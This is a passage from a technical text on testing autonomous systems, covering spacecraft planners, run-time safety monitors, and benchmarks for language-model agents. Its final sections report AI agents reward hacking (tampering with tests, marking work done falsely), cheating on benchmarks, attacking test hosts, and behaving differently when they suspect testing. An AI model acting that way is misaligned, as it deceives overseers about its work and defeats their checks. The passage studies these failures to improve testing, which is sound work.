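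The 1997 check had not covered the faulty code because the programmers wrote it afterwards. The researchers had also wanted to evaluate model checking, and did not have the resources to verify the whole executive. After the failure, they tested whether they could have found the error. On the Friday, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines without knowing where the error was. Others modelled part of that code over the weekend, and by Sunday a model checker found the deadlock. It helped that they knew the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and that several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

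| Fault | Checking plans during tests | Model checking the executive |
|---|---|---|
| A plan breaks a written requirement | Catches it if a test triggers it | Misses |
| The planner runs out of time | Catches it if a test triggers it | Misses |
| A plan breaks a rule that nobody wrote down | Misses | Misses |
| Two tasks in the executive deadlock | Misses | Catches it if the model includes the code |

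Proving the planner sound would not have prevented the deadlock either, because the plan was not at fault. Full code coverage could also have missed it, since every line can run without the tasks interleaving in the order that causes the deadlock. The most useful precaution would probably have been to search all later code for the pattern found in 1997, or to repeat the model checking before launch.

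### A planner on Mars

The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023. Before that, people on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance. The planner now schedules those activities, along with the rover's naps and the heating of its motors and instruments (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). If a drive ends early, the rover can start its next activity or go to sleep.

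The designers gave up completeness to save computing time. The planner takes activities in order of priority, puts each in the first place it finds that satisfies the constraints, and never moves it afterward. Suppose a hospital robot planned deliveries this way. An urgent delivery could go at 9:00 or 10:00, while a less urgent one could go only at 9:00. The robot would give the 9:00 slot to the urgent delivery and drop the other, although it had time for both. The Remote Agent's planner could undo earlier choices, so it could solve such problems, but it might search for too long.

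In return, the rover's team could prove that their planner always finishes. They showed that each part of the algorithm has an input of limited size (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). They also derived a formula for the running time, which grows by a factor of eight at most if the number of activities doubles and everything else stays the same. Partly because of this analysis, they replaced the numerical root-finding that calculated heating times with a table, so that this step always takes the same time.

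Otherwise the team relied mostly on testing. Parjan and Gaines report that they tested 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests and kept a table showing which tests covered each requirement. One requirement was that photographs meant to follow a drive did follow it. This requirements-based testing works for a solver because the requirements constrain the schedule without prescribing it. The team also turned plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars into tests for the new planner. Engineers looked through the results for behaviour they could not explain, which takes more effort than the Remote Agent's automatic checks but can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for.

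The only kind of formal method that *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) lists for this planner is static analysis, which looks for common mistakes in code without running it. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's flight software, which was unusually reliable. At that rate, the planner's code, which is about 56,000 lines long, would still contain five or six defects.

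By 25 September 2025, it had run 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 Martian days, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to fixed schedules. If the days were independent, this record would imply, with 95% confidence, that such anomalies occur on fewer than about one day in 220. Chien (2026), in a later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, puts the total at more than 700 Martian days by December 2025. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%.

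Engineers can check each plan instead of verifying the planner if they have time to do so before the plan is carried out. In December 2025, Perseverance drove 456 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned on Earth. The mission team tested the instructions on a detailed simulation of the rover before sending them (Kuthunur, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*). Engineers do not have time for such checks when an onboard planner changes the schedule.

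### Checking the domain model

Several of the important problems in testing Perseverance's planner concerned heating. The planner has to predict how long a motor will take to warm up, using tables of temperatures that it treats as constant for ten minutes at a time. An algorithm can use such tables exactly as designed and still start heating too late.

One precaution is to make the model conservative, for example by having a map show doubtful cells as blocked. Mars missions did this for years by overestimating how long activities would take. This can leave a lot of planned time unused. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than planned on average.

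Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose the hospital robot tries to enter 10,000 cells that its map shows as free and finds 30 of them blocked, an error rate of 0.3%. If the errors are independent, a route of 18 moves has a 1 − 0.997¹⁸ ≈ 5% chance of meeting at least one blocked cell. The hospital can use this estimate to decide whether to update the map more often. The estimate leaves out cells that the map wrongly shows as blocked, because the robot never tries to enter them. To find those errors, somebody has to send the robot past them or inspect the floor.

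Models also need maintenance after a system goes into use. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes changes to Perseverance's driving after the rover met dense boulder fields and steep slopes. The team ran thousands of simulations, then raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance required beneath it to 20 centimetres. They also added tables that predict how much the wheels will slip. After such a change, a proof that a route planner obeys the old limits would still be valid, but it would not cover the new ones.

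Researchers have long treated this as a separate problem. The *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005) included papers on inspecting and validating domain models. However, comparing predictions with events works only for what the model represents. A log of blocked and free cells does not record a wet floor, although it may show that the robot often arrives late on days when cleaners mop.

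### Cheaper proofs about code

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it, such as reserving too little space for the list of blocked cells. Engineers can prove that the code itself is correct, but this has taken a great deal of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

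AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person to manage the project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude has since written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It sometimes found and fixed bugs before proving the result.

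AI suits this work because a small, trusted program can check every proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Engineers don't need to trust the model or read the proof, but they do need to read the statement that the proof establishes.

That statement may be quite narrow. For one of the 123 libraries, Claude proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A result like this would rule out many serious bugs in Controller B's code, but the newest-first version could satisfy it and still take the long way round. It would not rule out a deadlock like the one on Deep Space 1 either, because that needed two tasks and the test programs run only one at a time. Engineers could ask for stronger proofs, and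 this becomes more realistic as proofs take less work, but somebody has to decide what to ask for. Kleppmann expects that decision to become the hard part. Chien makes a similar point about space missions, saying that the specifications engineers write for a proof may be wrong and need checking too.

AI helps least with the domain model, because no proof checker can compare a map with a hospital floor. A checker can reject a bad proof within seconds, which lets an AI try again thousands of times, but an error in the map may not appear until a robot hits a bed. AI can still draft a domain model, search it for contradictions, and look through logs for places where predictions keep failing. But if the map has no way to mark a cell as wet, the hospital needs someone to notice that wet floors matter, a sensor that can detect them, and trials to measure how far the robot skids. With those, an AI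 could probably update the planner and its proofs in an afternoon.

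## Putting a testable monitor around the solver

If the robot has range sensors, a small program can prevent a collision by braking whenever something is too close, even if the map wrongly shows a free cell there. This program is a run-time monitor. It is simpler than the solver, watches the solver's commands or the state of the system, and overrides unsafe commands. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

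The monitor has designed responses. Engineers can write down when the robot must brake, so testers can check the monitor with a condition-response matrix and requirements-based tests, which they could not use for the routes.

### How the monitor takes over

The Simplex architecture is a basic form of run-time assurance. It combines an unverified controller, such as a solver, with a verified fallback. The same steps repeat many times a second:

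1. The solver proposes a command, such as "continue at full speed".
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next step if it obeyed.
3. If that state is safe, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's command, such as "brake".

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule in a form close to this:

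command sent = u if φ(x, u) ∈ S, otherwise b

where x is the current state, u is the solver's command, φ(x, u) is the predicted next state, S is the set of safe states and b is the fallback's command.

A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. The safe states are those from which the fallback can prevent harm indefinitely, so engineers have to choose and verify the fallback before they can define the safe states.

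The monitor does not depend on how the solver works, so the hospital could replace Controller B's search with a neural network and keep it unchanged. Koopman and Wagner recommend giving the monitor all the safety requirements, so that a mistake by the main software makes the vehicle drive badly but not dangerously.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes a similar design for unmanned aircraft. It adds an "input manager", which checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses it. It also distinguishes the bound that a system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor steps in. For the delivery robot, the bound is contact with an obstacle, and the threshold is some distance from the obstacle.

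### A braking rule for the robot

Suppose the hospital buys a faster robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At full speed it covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres before the brakes respond and 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs 1.425 metres to stop.

A monitor that waited until the gap was 1.425 metres could still brake too late. If it checks the gap ten times a second, it might measure 1.43 metres, let the robot continue, and not check again until the gap is 1.28 metres. The threshold therefore needs another 0.15 metres for the distance the robot covers between checks. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 2.5 centimetres, the threshold at full speed becomes 1.6 metres.

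For any speed v, the rule is

brake if gap ≤ 0.3v + v²/2 + 0.025

where 0.3 seconds is the brakes' response time plus the time between checks. At 0.5 metres per second, the threshold is only 0.3 metres.

The monitor should set v to the higher of the measured speed and the speed the controller requests, because the robot may accelerate before it starts braking. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second with a gap of 0.31 metres, and Controller B requests full speed. If the robot accelerates as quickly as it brakes, it will reach 0.8 metres per second before the brakes respond, and will need about 0.5 metres to stop.

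### Testing the monitor

The rule gives an expected result for every test.

| Test | Measured speed (m/s) | Requested speed (m/s) | Measured gap (m) | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.61 | Pass the command on |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.60 | Brake |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.59 | Brake |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | Pass the command on |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Brake |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Brake |
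| 7 | 1.2 east and 0.9 north | 1.0 | 1.50 | Brake |
| 8 | −1.5 (reversing) | −1.5 | 1.00, behind the robot | Brake |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | "Not a number" | Brake |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No new reading since the last check | Brake |
| 11 | 1.0, already braking | 1.0 | 3.00 | Keep braking until stopped |

Tests 7 to 10 come from mistakes in real robots. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues fed unexpected inputs to robot software. In several systems, a negative speed or the special value "not a number" got past the speed limit. Our robot's rule has the same weakness if a programmer forgets to remove the minus sign, because a speed of −1.5 gives a threshold of 0.7 metres instead of 1.6. With "not a number", the monitor would not brake, because most programming languages treat any "less than" comparison with it as false.

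They also found that a drone's actual speed could exceed the limit in its software even when its speed in each direction was within that limit. In test 7, the robot's actual speed is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 metres per second, which requires braking at 1.6 metres. A monitor that used only the eastward speed would not brake until 1.1 metres.

Test 11 checks that the monitor doesn't repeatedly take control and give it back. Suppose the robot catches up with a slower porter. The monitor brakes, the gap grows, the controller speeds up again, and the robot jerks along behind the porter. A "latched" monitor avoids this by holding the brakes until a separate condition is met, in this case that the robot has stopped.

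Testers should also drive the real robot at a foam bed. If everything is within its specification, the robot will stop between 0 and 20 centimetres from the bed. The hospital would probably want more margin. Engineers can also prove that the rule works at every speed, which is much easier than proving anything about a complicated solver.

The same rule can serve as a test oracle while testers try out the solver. Zizyte and colleagues found 27 bugs in one ground vehicle's software. Testers looking only for software crashes would have missed 22 of them, which were found only because a program was checking rules such as speed limits.

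### Monitors in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since late 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, performance and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. When that path is about to come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

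Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to start installing it too.

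The count of rescues excludes crashes the system failed to prevent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, says that 75% of F-16 fatalities involve flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" because pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The developers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull out when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They also wrote requirements that testers can check directly. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

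More recent monitors intervene gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one called Guardrails on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it enforced limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when pilots tried to break them. Fourteen successes are weak evidence by themselves. If they were independent random trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The argument for Guardrails therefore relies heavily on its mathematical proof and on how well the proof's model matches the aircraft.

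Blending can make intervention smoother, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers it hard to verify because control shifts continuously between controllers. The paper considers Simplex a suitable alternative where computing power and time are limited. Simplex is also easier to test because each row of the table has only two possible responses.

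### Where the protection ends

A monitor protects a system only in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can handle it. ASTM defines coverage as the set of these situations, and requires designers to keep the system within it.

The robot's monitor could fail in either way. Its sensor might not detect a glass door. On a wet floor, the monitor might detect a bed but be unable to stop the robot in time. If the brakes were half as effective, the robot would need 2.55 metres to stop, so a monitor that braked at 1.6 metres would let it hit the bed at about 1 metre per second. All 11 tests would still pass, because their expected results assume a dry floor.

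The rule also assumes that obstacles stand still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres in the 1.8 seconds between the last check and a full stop. To stop before they meet, the robot would have to brake when the person is about 4.1 metres away, so it would hardly ever reach full speed in a busy corridor. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could wait until the person is 1.4 metres away, so the hospital might do better with a slower robot.

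**The need for a safe fallback.** Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Koopman and Wagner suggest a short "safing mission", such as pulling over to the side of the road. This still needs some autonomy, but the software can be much simpler because it has one task and has to work for only a few seconds. A delivery robot should not stop in a fire doorway, so its fallback may also have to include moving out of the way.

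The fallback also determines what the monitor should do when its own sensors fail. The robot can brake, as in tests 9 and 10. Auto GCAS must not activate if a system it relies on has failed, even though this leaves the pilot without protection. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

A monitor that checks for obstacles ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the robot will stop unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Engineers could require two obstacle reports in a row before the robot stops. If the errors were independent, false stops would fall to about one in 2,800 hours, but waiting for the second report would take another tenth of a second and raise the full-speed threshold to 1.75 metres. A shadow that lasts for several seconds would still cause a false stop.

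Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous approach in 10,000, and Controller B makes one dangerous approach in every 1,000 journeys. If these failures are independent, the robot will collide about once in 10 million journeys. But if both programs share a sensor that cannot detect glass, they will fail together at every glass door.

The estimate also changes if the solver starts to rely on the monitor. A solver that minimises journey time might drive at full speed towards every obstacle and let the monitor brake. With ten dangerous approaches on each journey, the robot would collide about once in 1,000 journeys, even though the monitor was no less reliable than before. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function. Testers should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes as well as whether it succeeds.

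### Testing the monitor and solver together

The monitor and the solver can each pass their own tests and still work badly together. Suppose the monitor stops the robot in front of a bed that is missing from the map. Because the bed isn't on the map, Controller B keeps the same route and commands the robot to continue. The monitor then stops the robot again, and this repeats, so the robot stays safe but never delivers the medicine.

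One fix is for the monitor to report the obstacle, so that the controller can mark the cell as blocked and plan another route. However, a single false alarm would then put a nonexistent bed on the map, and the robot may take detours around it for weeks if nothing removes it. Testers need to simulate real and false alarms during a journey and check that the robot finds another route, that it calls a porter if no other route exists, and that cells wrongly marked as blocked are eventually cleared.

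These tests add work, and the Department of Defense lists extra verification and complexity among the drawbacks of run-time assurance. It also describes an important benefit for testers, who can try riskier situations when a monitor is there to prevent an accident.

### Safe journeys that fail

The monitor does not make the three faulty versions of Controller B deliver better. It would stop the blind version in front of a bed, but the medicine would not arrive. It would not react to the newest-first version's long routes or the stale-map version's unnecessary detours, because neither brings the robot too close to anything.

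Engineers can also give the monitor rules about the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier monitors for driving mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its monitor checks whether, after a command, the vehicle could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor for the delivery robot might reject a route that would leave too little battery to return to the charger.

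To apply that rule, however, the monitor must calculate the distance to the charger along an unblocked route. This requires an accurate map and a route planner of its own, so testers have to judge the monitor's routes as well as Controller B's. The braking rule needs only a speed and a distance, so a tester can check it with a short table.

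## Testing language-model agents against requirements

Suppose the hospital adds a dispatcher, a language-model agent that reads messages from the wards and decides what the robot should do. A nurse might write, "Ward 7 needs its antibiotics before the two o'clock round, and if the robot gets stuck, send somebody on foot." The agent can call programs, known as tools, to look up a delivery, change its destination, send the robot, unlock the drawer or call a porter. Controller B still plans the routes and the monitor still brakes for obstacles, but the hospital must also test the dispatcher.

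### A fixed mapping that makes plans

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text contains a tool call, the program runs that tool and adds the result to the text. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, don't change during this process.

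A fixed mapping can still solve problems at run time, as Controller B's fixed search program does. The agent counts as a run-time solver if it predicts the results of several possible responses and picks one that serves its goal. Models often do this in writing before they act. Mint's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 to take on ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's service agent. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline did not allow, so the expected response was a refusal. The model instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. Nobody had specified this plan, which works only because the rules allow the flight change after the upgrade.

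If an agent replies immediately, a tester cannot easily tell whether it compared options first. The dispatcher may act as a solver for one message and more like the network that turns camera images into steering commands for the next, but in both cases nobody wrote down its response in advance.

The counting argument is even stronger for language-model agents than for Controller B. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, compared with about 10³⁰ maps of the floor. Nearly all of these messages are nonsense, but testers have no reliable way to group the rest. Quan, Wang and colleagues point out in *AgenTest* (2026) that an agent may follow a rule in one conversation and break it in another because the request was phrased differently. Code coverage reveals almost nothing, because the program does much the same arithmetic for every token and one short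 reply runs most of its code. The limit of 3/n after n successes still holds, under the same assumptions as before.

The lack of an explicit domain model is new. A tester can compare Controller B's map with the floor, but the dispatcher's knowledge of the hospital is partly in the text it has read and partly in its weights, where nobody can look up what it assumes about how long a porter takes. Engineers therefore have no explicit model to correct or to use in proving that the dispatcher's plans are legal.

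The dispatcher also receives its goals in ordinary language. When engineers wrote requirements for the robot, they replaced "promptly" with 300 seconds. The nurse's message leaves open whether 1:59 is early enough, so the agent has to decide what the requirement is as well as how to meet it. It may make a different decision on another run, because the program usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Some route planners use random numbers too, but an agent may make thousands of random choices in one conversation, and an early one can change everything that follows.

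### Policies and final states

A common way to test such agents is to give them a written policy and check what they have changed by the end. In *τ-bench* (2024), the first of a series of benchmarks from the AI company Sierra, the agent works for an airline or a shop. It has tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The score for each task is

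r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the necessary information.

The agent may reach that outcome in any way, so the test writers do not have to write down its responses. They still have to work out the outcome and may overlook another acceptable one. The cabin upgrade would probably fail such a check, because the expected database contains no change to the booking.

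Sierra extended the series in 2025 with τ²-bench, which added telephone support. In these tasks, the customer has tools too, and the agent has to explain how to use them. Sierra then added voice calls and a bank in *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. The newest version, *τ-Multilingual* (2026), tests voice agents in several languages. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank, which has 97 tasks and 698 documents of policies and procedures. An average task requires about 19 of the documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent learns of some tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

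Leading models pass most of the older tasks. On the versions that Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted for Japan in *J-tau*, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% for the airline tasks, 84.5% for the shop tasks and 99.4% for telephone support. The bank tasks are much harder. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, passed 25.5% of them at the first attempt, and that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. These figures predate the models of autumn 2026, which may well do better. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the models those documents, the best result was still only about 40%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

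People designed the tasks to test difficult points, so they are not a random sample of real requests, and the bank cannot conclude from them that an agent would fail 60% of its customers. Even a random sample of 97 requests would leave a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

The tests can also be faulty. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the script did not specify which to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing which card was in the answer key. The scoring program had a worse fault. If a model returned an empty reply, the program treated this as a technical error, retried, and left the run out of the results if the error persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues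 counted such errors as failures, it scored 28.7%.

### From a policy to test cases

An agent can also break a rule and still leave the database in an acceptable state. In an example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds it, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database looks the same as if Bob had asked. The agent's instructions required it to identify the customer, and the tool required a booking number, but nobody had written that the booking must belong to the customer. The dispatcher could make the same mistake if a nurse on ward 4 asked it to redirect ward 7's antibiotics.

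Quan and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such rules and tests each one. It uses language models to collect rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and to infer others from general knowledge of the business. It then rewrites them in a fixed form, which for the hospital might give:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Given | The delivery belongs to ward 7 and the person asking works on ward 4 |
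| When | That person asks the agent to change the destination |
| Then | The agent must not change it |

This is a row of a condition-response matrix, except that the last part rules out one response and the agent may choose any other.

A rule with several alternatives needs several such specifications. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours (C₁), the airline cancelled the flight (C₂), the ticket is for business class (C₃), or the customer has insurance that covers the reason (C₄). The agent must refuse only if

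¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

Making just one condition false is not enough to test a refusal, because another condition may still allow the cancellation. The program therefore writes one specification for each way to qualify and two for customers who don't qualify, one with no insurance and one with insurance that doesn't cover the reason for cancelling. For each specification, it sets up a database in which the "given" part is true, has a simulated customer make the request, and checks the agent's messages, tool calls and changes to the data.

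The program produced 551 specifications for the airline, retail and telephone agents of τ²-bench. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of them and agents using Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121, while the benchmark's own 278 tasks revealed only 5 and 8. Some of this difference comes from running more tests, but with 278 runs the program would still have found about 20 and 28. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final database alone would not have revealed it. Neither model is among the strongest available, and better agents would presumably break fewer specifications. A tester who checked only the final database could still miss their violations.

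Most violations appeared only when the simulated customer was difficult. One round of tests with a cooperative customer exposed 6 of DeepSeek's 89 violations. Two further rounds exposed the other 83 with customers who, for example, consented before hearing the details or narrowly missed a condition. Testing a near miss is the same tactic as testing a robotic arm at 3.1 feet when its limit is 3 feet.

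In 45 of DeepSeek's 89 cases, nobody had given the agent the rule. The hospital could try to fix such cases by writing the rule down, but agents sometimes break written rules. The instructions for all three agents forbid them to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. This rule is as plain as any in Controller A's table, but DeepSeek broke it in 69.3% of the tests with a cooperative customer, and Qwen in 32.2%. Quan and colleagues left these violations out of their totals.

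Automatically derived requirements also need checking. Reviewers judged 12% of the 551 specifications incorrect, including one that made the agent refuse post-office-box addresses for no stated reason. *AdaT²* (2026), which derives each test from a single policy condition, found that 22% to 36% of an earlier tool's tests required behaviour based only on a model's general knowledge. Such a test may reveal a missing requirement, but the hospital has to decide whether it wants the rule before a tester can fail the agent for breaking it.

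*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses traceability to catch some of these mistakes. Its software splits a policy into numbered requirements, translates them into formal rules, and looks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements. A language model given only a formal rule then describes it in English, and the software compares that description with the original requirement. This can catch a bad translation, but not a requirement that was wrong to begin with.

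Companies that train models also publish requirements for them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave in any application. Some parts are easy to test, such as the Model Spec's ranking of instructions by source. A tester can have a user contradict the developer and check which instruction the model follows. Absolute bans, such as both documents' ban on helping to make biological weapons, are as hard to confirm by testing as the robot's ban on entering operating theatres. Much of the rest requires honesty or good judgement, so testers have to turn it into norms before they can score conversations against it, often with another language model as the grader. The hospital can use such a document to decide which model to buy, but still has to write its own rule about who may redirect ward 7's antibiotics.

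### Eight successes in a row

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but it may fail the same task next time. If the dispatcher handles a request correctly with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, the probability of eight correct runs in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For a 90% chance of eight in a row, the dispatcher would have to succeed on about 98.7% of runs.

Benchmarks report this as pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in each of k independent trials. Testers run every task n times and count the successes, c. Their estimate for the task is

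C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the proportion of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds six times out of eight, the estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and this simpler method overestimates on average. The testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

The next table includes results from CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. The last column shows what the rate of repeated success would be if an agent had the same chance of succeeding on every task.

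| Benchmark and model | One run | Repeated runs | Repeated runs if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four) | 0.4% |
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four) | 2.0% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (three) | 31% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (three) | 30% |

GPT-5.5's result over four runs is about ten times what it would be if all tasks were equally difficult, so it must be quite reliable on some tasks and almost always fail others. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 is slightly better over one run but clearly worse over three. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists two agents with similar accuracy (83.1% and 80.8%) but different scores for outcome consistency (0.77 and 0.65).

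The hospital would have to treat these two kinds of failure differently. Suppose one agent fails at random on 10% of runs, and another always fails on the same 10% of tasks. Both score 90% on single runs, but if an agent must succeed on all eight runs of a task to pass it, the first scores 43% and the second still scores 90%. The second agent is easier to test, because one run of each task reveals its weaknesses, and the hospital can send the tasks it fails to a person. The hospital can rerun the first agent after a failure, and two independent attempts would both fail only 1% of the time. Rerunning helps only if something detects the failure and the first attempt did no harm.

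### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose the hospital judges the dispatcher by how many deliveries the database shows as complete within five minutes. An agent that can edit the database could mark each delivery complete when the robot leaves the pharmacy. The final state would match the expected one, but the ward might still be waiting. Controller B couldn't do this because its search covers only moves on the floor, whereas the dispatcher can do anything its tools allow.

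Researchers say an agent is reward hacking when it passes a check without doing the work. This behavior often comes from training that rewards models for passing checks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write code to fit the particular tests used, or tamper with the tests. It cites a finding that 72% of such episodes include an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. Testers who read the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing reward hacking, but could not rely on the reasoning to reveal every case.

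Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with a benchmark that measures how often models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

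Even the lowest rate could matter in a busy hospital. If the dispatcher had 100 similar opportunities to cheat each day and took each one with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days. At 4.1%, that rises to more than 98% of days. These figures are only illustrative, because real opportunities may be less tempting than those in the scenarios.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, and the next-lowest was 39%. Claude's rate was still more than twice its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of its own evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the model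 may miss some cheating. Common tactics include searching online for the answer and attacking the computer that hosts the test, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Testers can make cheating harder. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in benchmarks and describes a system that uses coding agents to search for exploits before anyone relies on the scores. The hospital should base its check on something the dispatcher cannot edit, such as a signal from the drawer or a nurse's signature.

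Models also often consider that they may be being tested. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found this substantially more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in its predecessor's. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, 3,000 successful simulated deliveries put an upper limit on its failure rate only for deliveries that look like tests. Running more of the same simulations would not help. The hospital could make the simulations more realistic by replaying real messages, but it would learn more by checking a random sample of real deliveries afterwards.

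### When simpler checks are enough

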